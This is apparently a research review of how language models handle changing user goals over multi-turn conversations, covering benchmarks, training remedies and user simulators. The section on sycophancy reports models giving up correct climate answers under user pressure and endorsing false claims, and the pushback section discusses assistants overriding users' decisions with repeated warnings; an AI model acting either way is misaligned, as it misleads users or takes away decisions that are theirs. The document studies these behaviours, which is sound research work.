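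By far the largest of these losses is the one described earlier, which occurs when the user reveals a task over several turns without changing the goal. Flaws in the database tasks probably inflate this loss, and it doesn't appear in every study. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks in which users add requirements but never replace them. The models completed 51.6% of the tasks when the requests came one at a time and 40.3% when they came all at once.

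The effect of neutral discussion also varies by domain. Accuracy fell by 12 points in Code and not at all in Database. Most of the fall in Code comes from three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which dropped from 88% to 58% after two questions about the name of the required function. Including Code therefore makes the other conditions look less harmful when they are compared with neutral discussion. Across the other three domains, a rejected change lowers accuracy by 5.5 points more than neutral discussion does, and an accepted change by 2.1 points more.

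A rejected proposal also lowers some models' scores more than others. Compared with their scores in the original conversation, Qwen3 8B dropped 19 points and GPT-5.6 Luna nine, while Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only two or three.

A proposal lowers accuracy even when everything is in one message, by 5.7 points if the user accepts it and 7.5 if the user rejects it. This suggests that the decision itself causes the difficulty, even without a long conversation. However, single-turn answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning, so some models may have run out of tokens while working through the proposal.

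### Treating what was mentioned as still in effect

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat a requirement as active because someone mentioned it, even after the user has rejected or replaced it. In one conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus, then says the revision doesn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the right answer was $6.

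Among conversations that a model answered correctly in the original version but wrongly after a decision, the rejected value appeared in 60% of the wrong answers that followed a rejection. The old value appeared in 31% of the wrong answers that followed an accepted change.

These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. The automatic search covers the whole response, so it also counts responses that mention the rejected value only to dismiss it. Chen and colleagues don't report how often correct answers contain the rejected value, which would be the natural comparison. If most errors after an accepted change don't contain the old value, something else must be causing many of them.

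*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment that varied what the model was told. The experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B conversations in which users add, change and withdraw formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It measured *relapse*, the share of withdrawn rules that the model still followed. Relapse was 11% in ordinary conversation and 8% when each request came with a correct list of the active rules. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 33%, even though the model had more information about what the user wanted.

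A reminder can also help. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested a different 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 8B, on Python tasks in which the user asks for several extra helper functions and later withdraws one request. A one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. The two experiments differ in model, task and wording, so it is unclear which of these matters.

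Zhu's results also suggest that stronger models largely avoid the problem in simple cases. Qwen3 8B still wrote the withdrawn function about 1% of the time with two such requests and 40% of the time with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did in about 600 conversations each.

Accuracy falls further after several rejected proposals than after one. After four, accuracy on Intent-Eval was 20.8 points lower than in the original conversation, compared with 8.1 points lower after the same amount of neutral discussion. The first rejection accounted for three quarters of the 20.8-point drop. These figures are averages over four fairly small models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, so they probably overstate the effect on the best current assistants.

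### Whether the changing goal is to blame

The claim that models fail because goals change combines three premises: that conversation length isn't responsible, that the changes do harm beyond spreading the requirements across turns, and that models lose track of the current goal. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

#### Conversation length

Conversation length alone seems to have little effect. In Tack and colleagues' control experiment, GPT 5.1 scored 87% in math after a four-turn conversation with one change of each kind. With three of the messages repeated, for seven turns in total, it scored 87.5%. When the three extra turns instead contained a second change of each kind, the score fell to 82%. However, repeated messages are easy for the model to handle because they add no new information, and adding neutral questions did lower scores by a few points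 in Intent-Eval.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, ran a similar control with Qwen3.5 122B on 125 tasks of several kinds. The model averaged 0.778 when it received the complete request in one message, and 0.734 when the user stated everything in the first message and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. In equally long conversations where the user added, replaced and withdrew requirements, it averaged 0.469. Math was an exception, as the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of conversation, but there were only 21 math problems.

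#### Changes or scattered requirements

This experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 comes from changing the goal, because the two conversations also differ in when the user states the requirements. The user states every requirement in the first message of the control, but spreads the final requirements over many messages in the other conversation. Intent-Eval shows that spreading requirements out can cause a large loss even when none of them change.

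Heavy revision probably adds to the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at three levels of difficulty, with more replaced and withdrawn requirements at each level. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. The models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when given them as complete requests, 29–45% in the easiest conversations and 18–26% in the hardest. But the hardest conversations were also the longest, averaging 37 turns in calibration runs.

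*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of changing requirements by giving coding agents different histories that lead to the same final requirements. One history states the requirements directly, one repeats them, one splits them up, one replaces an old rule, and one cancels a temporary request. The agents see the whole history before writing any code. The type of history made almost no difference on average. Fourteen agent configurations succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct statement and 78.7% with the other histories.

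Wu and colleagues emphasize that in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct statement, it failed with at least one of the four other histories. Chance could produce a similar number, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the history, would fail at least one of four attempts 34% of the time. The study also used only five tasks. Still, the equal averages agree with Tack and colleagues' coding results, in which two revisions did not measurably reduce GPT 5.5's performance.

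One or two clear revisions do little harm to performance in any of these tests. Task switches do much more harm in math and database work, and long series of replacements and withdrawals probably do too.

#### Tracking the goal

After the user changes a requirement or task, a model can fail because it misidentifies the user's current goal, or because it identifies the goal correctly but still gives a wrong answer. To distinguish these failures in math conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal at the end of each turn, and another model compared the reply with the true goal.

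| Two changes of this kind | Goal stated correctly (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 98 | 97 |
| Revisions | 96 | 96.5 |
| Task switches | 82 | 87 |

The two columns are close for disclosures and revisions, and both fall sharply for switches. Losing track of the goal could therefore explain nearly all the errors in these math conversations, but the study doesn't match the errors case by case. After switches, the model answered correctly more often than it stated the goal correctly, so the comparison may have been too strict.

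#### Acting on a goal it knows

Losing track of the current goal may not fully explain why accuracy falls after a user switches task. Tack and colleagues tested this by giving GPT 5.5 a *perfect recap* after each user message in conversations about database queries. The recap restated the current task and all the active details the user had revealed. After two task switches, it raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% on complete requests. A simpler reminder, which only asked the model to list the relevant conditions before answering, helped less. None of the conversations with a recap reached 80%, though on 100 queries the remaining five-point gap is only five errors.

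Zhang and colleagues found a larger remaining gap. In a separate run, Qwen3.5 122B scored 0.367 in conversations of medium difficulty. Giving it the exact final requirements raised its score to 0.549, less than halfway back to 0.778. Qwen received the requirements only at the last step, with the whole earlier conversation still in its context. GPT 5.5 had a correct statement of the goal from the second turn onward, so it had less chance to build up work on the wrong goal.

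Shortening the conversation didn't reliably help, probably because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement. Two systems that summarize or compress the history scored 0.354 and 0.392. Zhang and colleagues' own system, StateForge, keeps a list of the active requirements and removes conclusions that depended on old ones. It scored 0.467, but in a follow-up experiment with the same computing budget, they couldn't distinguish its results from those of a simple recap.

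The user can also supply a recap. In simulated delivery, travel and shop tasks, the same model earned 70% of the available credit when it received the complete request and 59% when the request changed during the task. When the user restated the final request at the end, it earned 72%. A benchmark whose simulated user restates the request before the final answer could therefore hide the effect of changing requests. The model fully completed 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the restatement improved only partial credit.

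*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), an older customer-service benchmark, also suggests that noticing a new goal and achieving it are separate abilities. It counted a switch as "recovered" if the agent acknowledged the new goal without transferring the customer to a person. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Yet Claude had the highest task score, 69.9% compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%. These models are now well out of date, but scoring acknowledgments still doesn't show whether an agent achieved the new goal.

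### Training models to follow the active intent

Models do much better with a complete request, and Chen and colleagues' remedy, Intent-OPSD, makes use of this. It is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here both start as copies of the same model. The student receives the whole conversation, while the teacher receives only a complete request that matches the user's decision. If the user rejected a change from 4 bags of onions to 2, the teacher's request is for 4 bags, and if the user accepted it, the request is for 2.

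The student writes the final answer. At each token, training compares the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible next token:

loss = average over tokens of JS(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Training adjusts only the student, which needs neither the teacher nor the complete request afterward. Chen and colleagues also trained a comparison model in the ordinary way, by having it reproduce the teacher's correct answers. Averaged over four models and four domains, the results were:

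| Conversation | Before training (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Intent-OPSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Neutral | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Change accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Change rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Average | 40.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

Intent-OPSD's average gain of 10.8 points is substantial, but most of it seems to come from teaching models to assemble a scattered request rather than to handle decisions better. The largest gain, 13.3 points, is in the original conversations, where the user never proposes a change. The smallest, 7.1 points, is after a rejected change, where ordinary training did slightly better. The gap between these two conditions therefore grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. Intent-OPSD does help with accepted changes, where it beat ordinary training by almost eight points.

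Rewarding correct final answers can also help. Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on math conversations with changing requests, using fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on these conversations rose from 64% to 76%. Its accuracy on complete requests did not fall, and was 95% after training.

Varshney and Yadav's training experiments suggest that learning to track the user's goal may not be enough to make a model act on it. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to write down the active and withdrawn rules before each reply. On the kinds of rule it had trained on, its list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but relapse rose from 11% to 26%. The model correctly listed a rule as withdrawn and then followed it anyway. Training it to follow rules had apparently also made it more likely to follow withdrawn ones.

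Varshney and Yadav reduced relapse to 4% with a short further stage of training. They paired replies that followed a withdrawn rule with replies to the same conversation that ignored it, and trained the model to prefer the latter. The accuracy of the model's lists hardly changed, but the whole procedure lowered its score on IFEval, a single-turn test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original's recovered most of that loss. However, relapse on a test that included new kinds of rule then rose from 9% to 15%, slightly above the 13% measured before any training.

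## When the latest request should be questioned

Tests of revisions and task switches treat the user's latest decision as final, and usually it should be. But users don't have the same authority over everything they say. These three messages could all arrive late in the restaurant conversation, and they call for different replies:

- *A changed goal.* The user asks for Brooklyn instead of Manhattan. Where to eat is the user's decision, so the assistant should search in Brooklyn.
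- *A false statement.* One guest can't eat gluten, and the assistant has warned against the seitan. The user replies that seitan is gluten-free. Seitan is wheat gluten, whatever the user believes, so the assistant should repeat the warning.
- *A plan that breaks the user's own limit.* The user has set a limit of $1,500 for twelve people. They choose a menu at $80 a head ($960), add wine at $35 a head ($420), and then ask for the private room, which costs $300. Each request is reasonable, but the total is now $1,680.

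In the third case, the assistant can use arithmetic to check whether there is a conflict. If there is, it should tell the user before booking, so they can decide whether to raise the limit or give up the wine.

### Goals that are the user's to change

AgentChangeBench, the customer-service benchmark by Rana and colleagues, covers only changed goals. It has 315 tasks in banking, air travel and retail. In each, a simulated customer works through a preset list of goals and often says when it is moving to the next one. In one task, the customer asks a bank to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge.

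The benchmark measures how long an agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, make the first relevant tool call, and achieve the goal. If the customer switches goals at position 10 in the transcript and the agent reaches these stages at positions 12, 13 and 15, its times are 2, 3 and 5. The recovery rates given earlier don't depend on the last two times, so an agent can recover and still work badly. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88% of switches, but 89% of its tool calls were redundant, mostly because it repeated the same lookups.

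An agent scores better on all three times when it follows the new request quickly. That suits these tasks, because the customer's goals never conflict. But an agent that followed every new message without question would lose nothing on the recovery measures. Rana and colleagues list conflicting goals and customers who push against company policy as topics for future tests.

### Facts that are not

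*Sycophancy* is the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how well models handle climate questions. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some models even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement.

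The 80% figure covers only the answers that changed, so it doesn't show how often models abandon right answers when a user objects. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report gives no results by model for this experiment and names only two of the 15 models. He tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about false climate claims, and only one of the three chatbots gave way. The test was very small, but it is a reminder that "every model gave way" could cover a model that yields once as well as one that yields constantly.

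Some older models show a similar weakness. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations with repeated false statements. All seven were more susceptible to these statements on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". The ranking of the models is less reliable than these findings, because DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable mostly due to sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

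#### How much an objection should count

Giving way isn't always a mistake, because an objection is some evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose that an assistant answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. Users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 9 objections to right answers and 6 to wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right has fallen from 90% to

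9 / (9 + 6) = 60%.

The assistant should check its work, but if checking turns up nothing, it should keep its answer. On an obscure topic where it answers only 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the same users would object to 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The chance that the answer is right would then be 6 / 30, or 20%, and the assistant should probably give way. (These numbers are invented, and users may also know less about obscure topics.)

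Some of the extra susceptibility on obscure topics could therefore be reasonable. Alternating between answers is harder to defend, since a user who repeats a statement adds little or no new evidence. Accepting fabricated evidence that the model could recognize as false is also harder to defend.

The climate experiment challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score. The Arizona researchers also measured how often models corrected their errors, and four of the seven did so every time they got a second chance. But a model that reversed itself whenever a user asked it to reconsider might also do well on that measure, so each result is hard to interpret without the other.

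### Plans that outgrow their limits

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a conversation has led to a bad final request. Its 490 scenarios cover five types of challenge and nine areas of everyday life, such as food, travel and careers. The table gives an example of each type of challenge, with the average and range of nine models' scores.

| Challenge | Example | Average passed (%) | Range (%) |
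|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful multi-constraint following | One dinner guest can eat dairy again and another has canceled; the user asks for a menu check | 92 | 87–96 |
| Constraint collision | The user can spend at most $750 on a camera, but a friend praises one that costs $899 | 57 | 49–79 |
| Preference override | The user prefers spreadsheets for everything, but one report needs a live, interactive dashboard | 57 | 48–73 |
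| Scope creep | A small bakery's partnership with a coffee shop grows beyond what its staff can handle | 25 | 10–44 |
| Goal shift | The user asks whether a business plan is viable, then moves on to carrying it out before settling the question | 25 | 11–54 |

"Goal shift" in TurnFlow means almost the opposite of what it means in AgentChangeBench. In AgentChangeBench, a good agent follows the customer to the next goal, whereas in TurnFlow, a good assistant stops the user and returns to the unanswered question.

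The user simulator has three parts. A language model reads the assistant's reply and notes what the assistant did, a fixed set of rules decides how the user should respond, and a language model puts that response into words. The rules keep the simulated user from giving away the answer or leaving out an important limit.

The result depends on the final reply. Each scenario has *required elements* (facts, decisions or warnings the reply should contain) and *forbidden elements* (claims or actions it should avoid). In the bakery scenario, the reply must say that the commitments exceed the bakery's labor, production and capital. It must not treat the full plan as feasible or give a timeline without raising the conflict. A language model extracts the evidence from the reply, and ordinary code applies the scenario's rules to it. Some rules require every element, while others accept a certain number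 or fail a reply for one forbidden element.

#### The spreadsheet

In one scope creep scenario, a beginner wants help making an inventory tracker with Excel's built-in programming language. This is a reasonable project for a beginner. Over the next few turns, the user asks for barcode scanning, a connection to the shop's Square payment system, real-time updates across several locations, automated dealings with suppliers, and demand forecasts. Each request is plausible, and an assistant can say something useful about it. Finally, the user asks for a timeline to build the whole system within a couple of months.

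By now the tracker has become an enterprise software project, and a reply passes only if it rejects the timeline. The model in the published example identified the project's increased complexity but still produced a plan measured in months, so it failed.

#### Strong trackers, weak objectors

Kimi-K3 passed the most scenarios, 292 out of 490, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed 288, which is too close to rank them. Scores differ much more between categories. GPT-5.5 had the best score for tracking constraints (96%) and for overriding preferences (73%), but passed only 12% of the goal shift scenarios.

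The categories are also harder to compare because they differ in subject. Eighty-one of the 100 tracking scenarios concern food, while 72 of the 114 goal shift scenarios concern careers. Checking a menu against a list of allergies has a more definite answer than most career advice does. Part of the gap between 92% and 25% may therefore come from the subject matter, but models can still clearly keep track of a user's constraints without objecting when a plan no longer fits them.

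On 200 scenarios from an earlier version of the benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues tried telling models to track the user's requirements, write running summaries, or check their final answers. None of these raised the overall pass rate by more than about half a point. Self-checking led models to revise 60% of their answers in scope creep scenarios, but turned no failures into passes. In one scenario, tracking requirements led a model to treat the user's general liking for do-it-yourself work as a firm rule and advise them to replace a 200-amp electrical panel without an electrician.

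### The same case in one message

Chen, Li and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. They took 320 cases that models had consistently failed, put all the user's facts, limits and the final request into one message, and tested the models again. The models now passed exactly half of them. As a check, they did the same with 342 cases that models had consistently passed in conversation. Both groups come from the benchmark's original set of scenarios.

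| Challenge | Failures that passed in one message (%) | Passes that still passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful multi-constraint following | 81 | 91 |
| Constraint collision | 78 | 92 |
| Preference override | 55 | 73 |
| Scope creep | 34 | 55 |
| Goal shift | 2 | 14 |

Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the recoveries to the model's earlier commitments. In a scope creep conversation, the model may recognize the limits at first, then accommodate one request after another, and finally write a plan for a project it would have rejected if asked for all of it at once. This explanation seems plausible for the spreadsheet, where helping with each feature makes it awkward to say later that the project is impossible.

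However, the restatement both removes the assistant's earlier replies and gathers requirements that were scattered over many messages. Scattering lowers scores even when the user's request never changes, and Li, Li and colleagues recovered little accuracy by erasing only the assistant's replies. Their tasks didn't involve growing plans, so commitments could matter more here. In another TurnFlow experiment, 62.5% of failed cases passed when the model received the complete earlier conversation of a model that had passed, but that conversation had different user messages as well as different replies.

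The conversation can't be the main reason models fail goal shift cases, where they do worst, because only one of the 64 failed cases passed when restated in a single message. The restatement also turned 19 of the 22 goal shift passes into failures. One possible reason is that the assistant had often raised the doubts about the plan, and a message containing only the user's side leaves them out. Earlier replies may therefore also help, since a model that has already objected may be more likely to object again.

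### Who decides when to push back

TurnFlow's results depend on its pass rules, which Chen, Li and colleagues describe as "authored conversational policies". A user might disagree with those policies and want the assistant to do as it is told.

This objection has little force in the camera scenario. The user sets an absolute maximum of $750, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends the $899 camera and suggests buying it used or refurbished, although the user never mentioned such an offer. We can see that this is a mistake without a theory of good advice, because it breaks the user's own rule.

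A goal shift scenario about a new graduate is much less clear. The graduate plans to earn $2,800 a month by managing social media for eight clients. GPT-5.5 questions the plan's arithmetic and capacity. Later, just before visiting the first shop, the graduate asks whether there is anything else to think about. GPT-5.5 helps with the pitch and fails the scenario, while Kimi K2.5 stops the graduate, returns to the problems with the plan, and passes.

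Either reply is defensible. The question gives the assistant an opening to raise a serious problem that the user has ignored. But the user has already heard the warning, and visiting one shop takes little effort and might show whether the plan can work. An assistant that repeats a warning until the user changes course has taken over the user's decision.

The rules also differ in strictness. As described, the bakery rules seem to allow a timeline if the reply raises the conflict, whereas the spreadsheet rule rejects the timeline outright. In goal shift scenarios, the language model that reads the final reply has to label it as either blocking or allowing the plan, with no separate label for a reply that states the problem clearly and then helps.

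Chen, Li and colleagues answer that their rules call for pausing only when the conversation has made the plan invalid, and that other categories reward completing the task. That is true of the benchmark as a whole, but every scenario in the scope creep and goal shift categories is supposed to end in an invalid plan. Neither category has matching scenarios in which the plan grows and remains feasible, so a model that objected to every large project could score well in both.

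Human checks partly support the rules. Three annotators reviewed 100 scenarios and accepted the pass criteria in 89 of them by majority vote, so flawed scenarios are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 75%. But the annotators judged whether the criteria followed from the scenario and whether they allowed reasonable alternatives, not whether someone in the user's position would prefer the passing reply.

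The scores also depend on the details of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 5% of the goal shift scenarios in the original evaluation and 27% in the updated one, which had some new scenarios and used different models for the simulator and evidence extraction. The 25% average for goal shift is best read as how often models stop a user under these rules, and it probably understates how often they notice that something is wrong.

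### Rewarding both kinds of judgment

An evaluation can pair a conversation in which the user changes a goal with a closely matched one in which the user disputes a correct fact, and reward the assistant for adapting only in the first. The user should sound equally confident in both, so that the assistant can't tell from the tone which reply is right.

| What differs | Version where the assistant should go along | Version where it should not |
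|---|---|---|
| Goal or fact | "Actually, make it Brooklyn." | "Actually, seitan is gluten-free." |
| Who is right | The user corrects a real mistake | The user disputes a right answer |
| The limit | The user adds the private room and raises the limit to $1,700 | The user adds the private room and doesn't mention the limit |

The scoring rule matters as much as the pairs. An assistant that always gives way passes every first version and fails every second one, and an assistant that never gives way does the reverse, so each averages 50%. If the evaluator gives credit only when an assistant handles both versions correctly, each scores zero. Separate rates for each column are still useful because they show whether a model gives way too often or too rarely.

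Tests of factual disputes should also include cases where the user brings new evidence. A model should change its answer when the user provides a genuine menu that contradicts it, and keep its answer when the user only repeats the claim or mentions a job title. Every case needs a known right answer, so obscure topics are harder to test, although the Arizona results suggest that models most need testing on them.

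For the third pair, the test should continue after the assistant raises the conflict. A simulated user could reply that the extra $180 is fine, and the assistant would then have to book the room. The test would then distinguish pointing out a problem from refusing to help, and a verifier could check that the warning came before the booking and that the booking followed the user's decision. This also avoids the choice between blocking and allowing that TurnFlow's goal shift rule requires.

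Unnecessary warnings should lower the score, just as unnecessary clarifying questions should. An assistant that is only listing possible rooms can put the new total next to each one and carry on.

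## Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Almost every interactive result described so far depends on a user simulator. A simulator that is more patient or better informed than real people makes the assistant look better than it is, while one that forgets to mention a requirement makes it look worse. Researchers have looked for such errors by varying the simulator to see whether scores change, and by giving people the same tasks.

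### Four ways to play the user

The main designs differ in how much of the user's side they fix in advance.

| Design | Where the next user message comes from | What could happen in the restaurant search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The designer wrote it beforehand | The assistant asks about diet, and the user replies by changing the area to Brooklyn |
| Replayed transcript | A user sent it in an earlier conversation, perhaps with another assistant | The user thanks the assistant for a suggestion it never made |
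| Free-form model | A language model improvises from a description of the user | The user forgets the vegan guests, or settles for Queens |
| Model with rule-controlled disclosure | Fixed rules choose what to reveal, and a language model puts it into words | The assistant suggests a steakhouse, and the user mentions the vegan guests |

Scripts and replays are easy to repeat, but they don't adapt to the assistant's replies. A free-form model can react to anything, but its reactions may change the task. Rules keep the task intact, but they limit the simulated user to reactions the designer foresaw.

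Chen and colleagues, who designed TurnFlow, compared its rule-controlled simulated user with two others in 40 scenarios. They counted a conversation as faithful if the user disclosed the important facts, asked the intended final question, and didn't solve or contradict the task. The rule-controlled user did this in 35 conversations, compared with 14 for a user whose disclosures followed a plan made before the conversation and three for a free-form user given the full scenario. In one scenario, a parent needs a children's camp that costs less than 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The free-form user moved the lesson, raised the budget and chose the camp that violated both original constraints, so the assistant had no conflict to notice.

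A real parent might do exactly that. Faithfulness here means that the simulator ran the test its designers intended, and it is little evidence of how people behave. Annotators rated the rule-controlled user's messages 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but they didn't compare them with messages from people in the same situation.

### Changing the simulator

Chen and colleagues also ran 200 matched cases from an earlier version of TurnFlow with the user's side produced in four ways:

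| User's side of the conversation | Passed (%) |
|---|---|
| A complete earlier conversation, with only the final reply new | 32.5 |
| Frozen user messages from an earlier run | 35.0 |
| The rule-controlled simulator | 36.5 |
| Templates that state the planned facts | 43.5 |

The first three results differ by at most eight cases. Templates were easier, probably because they contain every fact in full, whereas a language model may paraphrase a fact or leave part of it out.

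Although these averages are similar, individual cases changed substantially. The researchers took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and replayed the first model's user messages to the second. The failing model then passed 45.8% of the time. When they instead gave the passing model the user messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. Replaying the assistant's side as well raised both figures to just over 60%. When a model received its own earlier transcript, at most 3.6% of verdicts changed.

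A transcript therefore depends partly on the model that produced it. If that model warned the user about the budget, the user's next message responds to the warning, and a second model replaying the transcript benefits from a warning it never gave. The experiment covers only cases where two models had different results, and it doesn't show how many verdicts would have changed in a fresh conversation with the same simulator. Even so, a benchmark that replays one model's conversations may give a reasonable average and still be unfair to particular models.

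Replacing the language model inside TurnFlow's simulator made less difference. Across 100 scenarios and three simulator models, no assistant's pass rate changed by more than four points, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with every simulator model. The rules determine what the simulated user does, so the language model has a limited effect on the test.

The simulated developer in SWE-INTERACT has more freedom to decide what to inspect and which problem to raise. Raghavendra and colleagues modeled it on the most common type of user in the SWE-chat sessions, a demanding expert who writes short messages and corrects details. They also tried a neutral developer with a generic prompt, and had two different models play the demanding one.

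| Agent | Complete request (%) | Neutral developer (%) | Demanding developer, played by Opus 4.7 (%) | Demanding developer, played by GPT 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

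The two leaders scored 19 to 28 points lower than with the complete request, whichever developer they worked with. GPT 5.5 was ahead when Opus 4.7 played the developer, and Opus 4.8 was ahead when GPT 5.5 did. Opus 4.8's eight-point improvement amounts to six tasks out of 75, so chance could explain much of it. But GPT 5.5 also behaved differently from Opus 4.7 as the developer. It sent nearly twice as many messages to most agents and searched their files about four to six times as often, which gave them more complete feedback. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with the neutral developer than with the complete request, so the claim that conversation hurts every agent does not hold when the persona changes.

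*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same customer-service agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. It used the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, where the agent handles requests such as returns and exchanges by looking up and changing records in a database. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point difference between two agents would usually look like a meaningful improvement.

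### Copying how developers write

UserSWE bases part of its simulator on real developers' behavior. Wu and colleagues had a language model label 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant, and used the 13,530 in which the code changed. The labels record how clearly the developer described the symptom and whether they suggested a cause. For example, if exported dates come out a day early, one developer might report exactly that, while another might say only that "the export looks off". Either might also guess at the cause, rightly or wrongly.

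In 53% of these sessions, the developer's first message described the symptom clearly but gave no cause. In 23% it was vague and gave no cause, and in 19% it gave both a clear symptom and the correct cause. Of the sessions that lasted five turns, fewer than 3% had both throughout.

The simulator draws a sequence of writing styles with these frequencies before the test starts, so every agent gets the same sequence on a given task. To measure the effect of realism, the researchers reran 50 single-issue tasks with an ideal user, who was always clear and always right about the cause. The scores below are the length-discounted pass rates described earlier, which give more credit for finishing in fewer turns.

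| Agent | Ideal user | Realistic user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three agents did worse with the realistic user and Kimi-K3 did better, but their ranking stayed the same. With only 50 tasks, some of these changes are probably due to chance. They are also fairly small, which suggests that these agents can cope with vague wording and a few wrong guesses.

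The sessions calibrate only how the simulated user writes. The designers chose what it knows and how much it reveals at a time. It also keeps going until the tests pass or the turns run out, while a real developer can give up after two bad fixes.

### People doing the same tasks

Replacing the simulator with people is the more direct check. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant received written instructions for four τ-bench retail tasks and chatted with the same GPT-4o agent.

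The researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate across the set was 50% by design. With American participants as the customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

People and the simulated customer had similar overall success rates, but their rates differed at individual levels of difficulty. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. The gap between people and the simulator averaged 15.1 percentage points over the six levels. Part of this gap would appear in any repeat of the test, because five runs measure difficulty only roughly. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about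 a third of the time. That probably doesn't explain a rise from zero to 31%, although with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. Some of the human failures may come from role-playing, because a participant who forgets an item in someone else's instructions fails the task, whereas a real customer usually remembers what they came for.

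Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover retail and air travel, with three people per task. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

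The simulated customers were easier to work with than real people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed just those and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. The simulated customers also gave more information at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake.

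Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each habit, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

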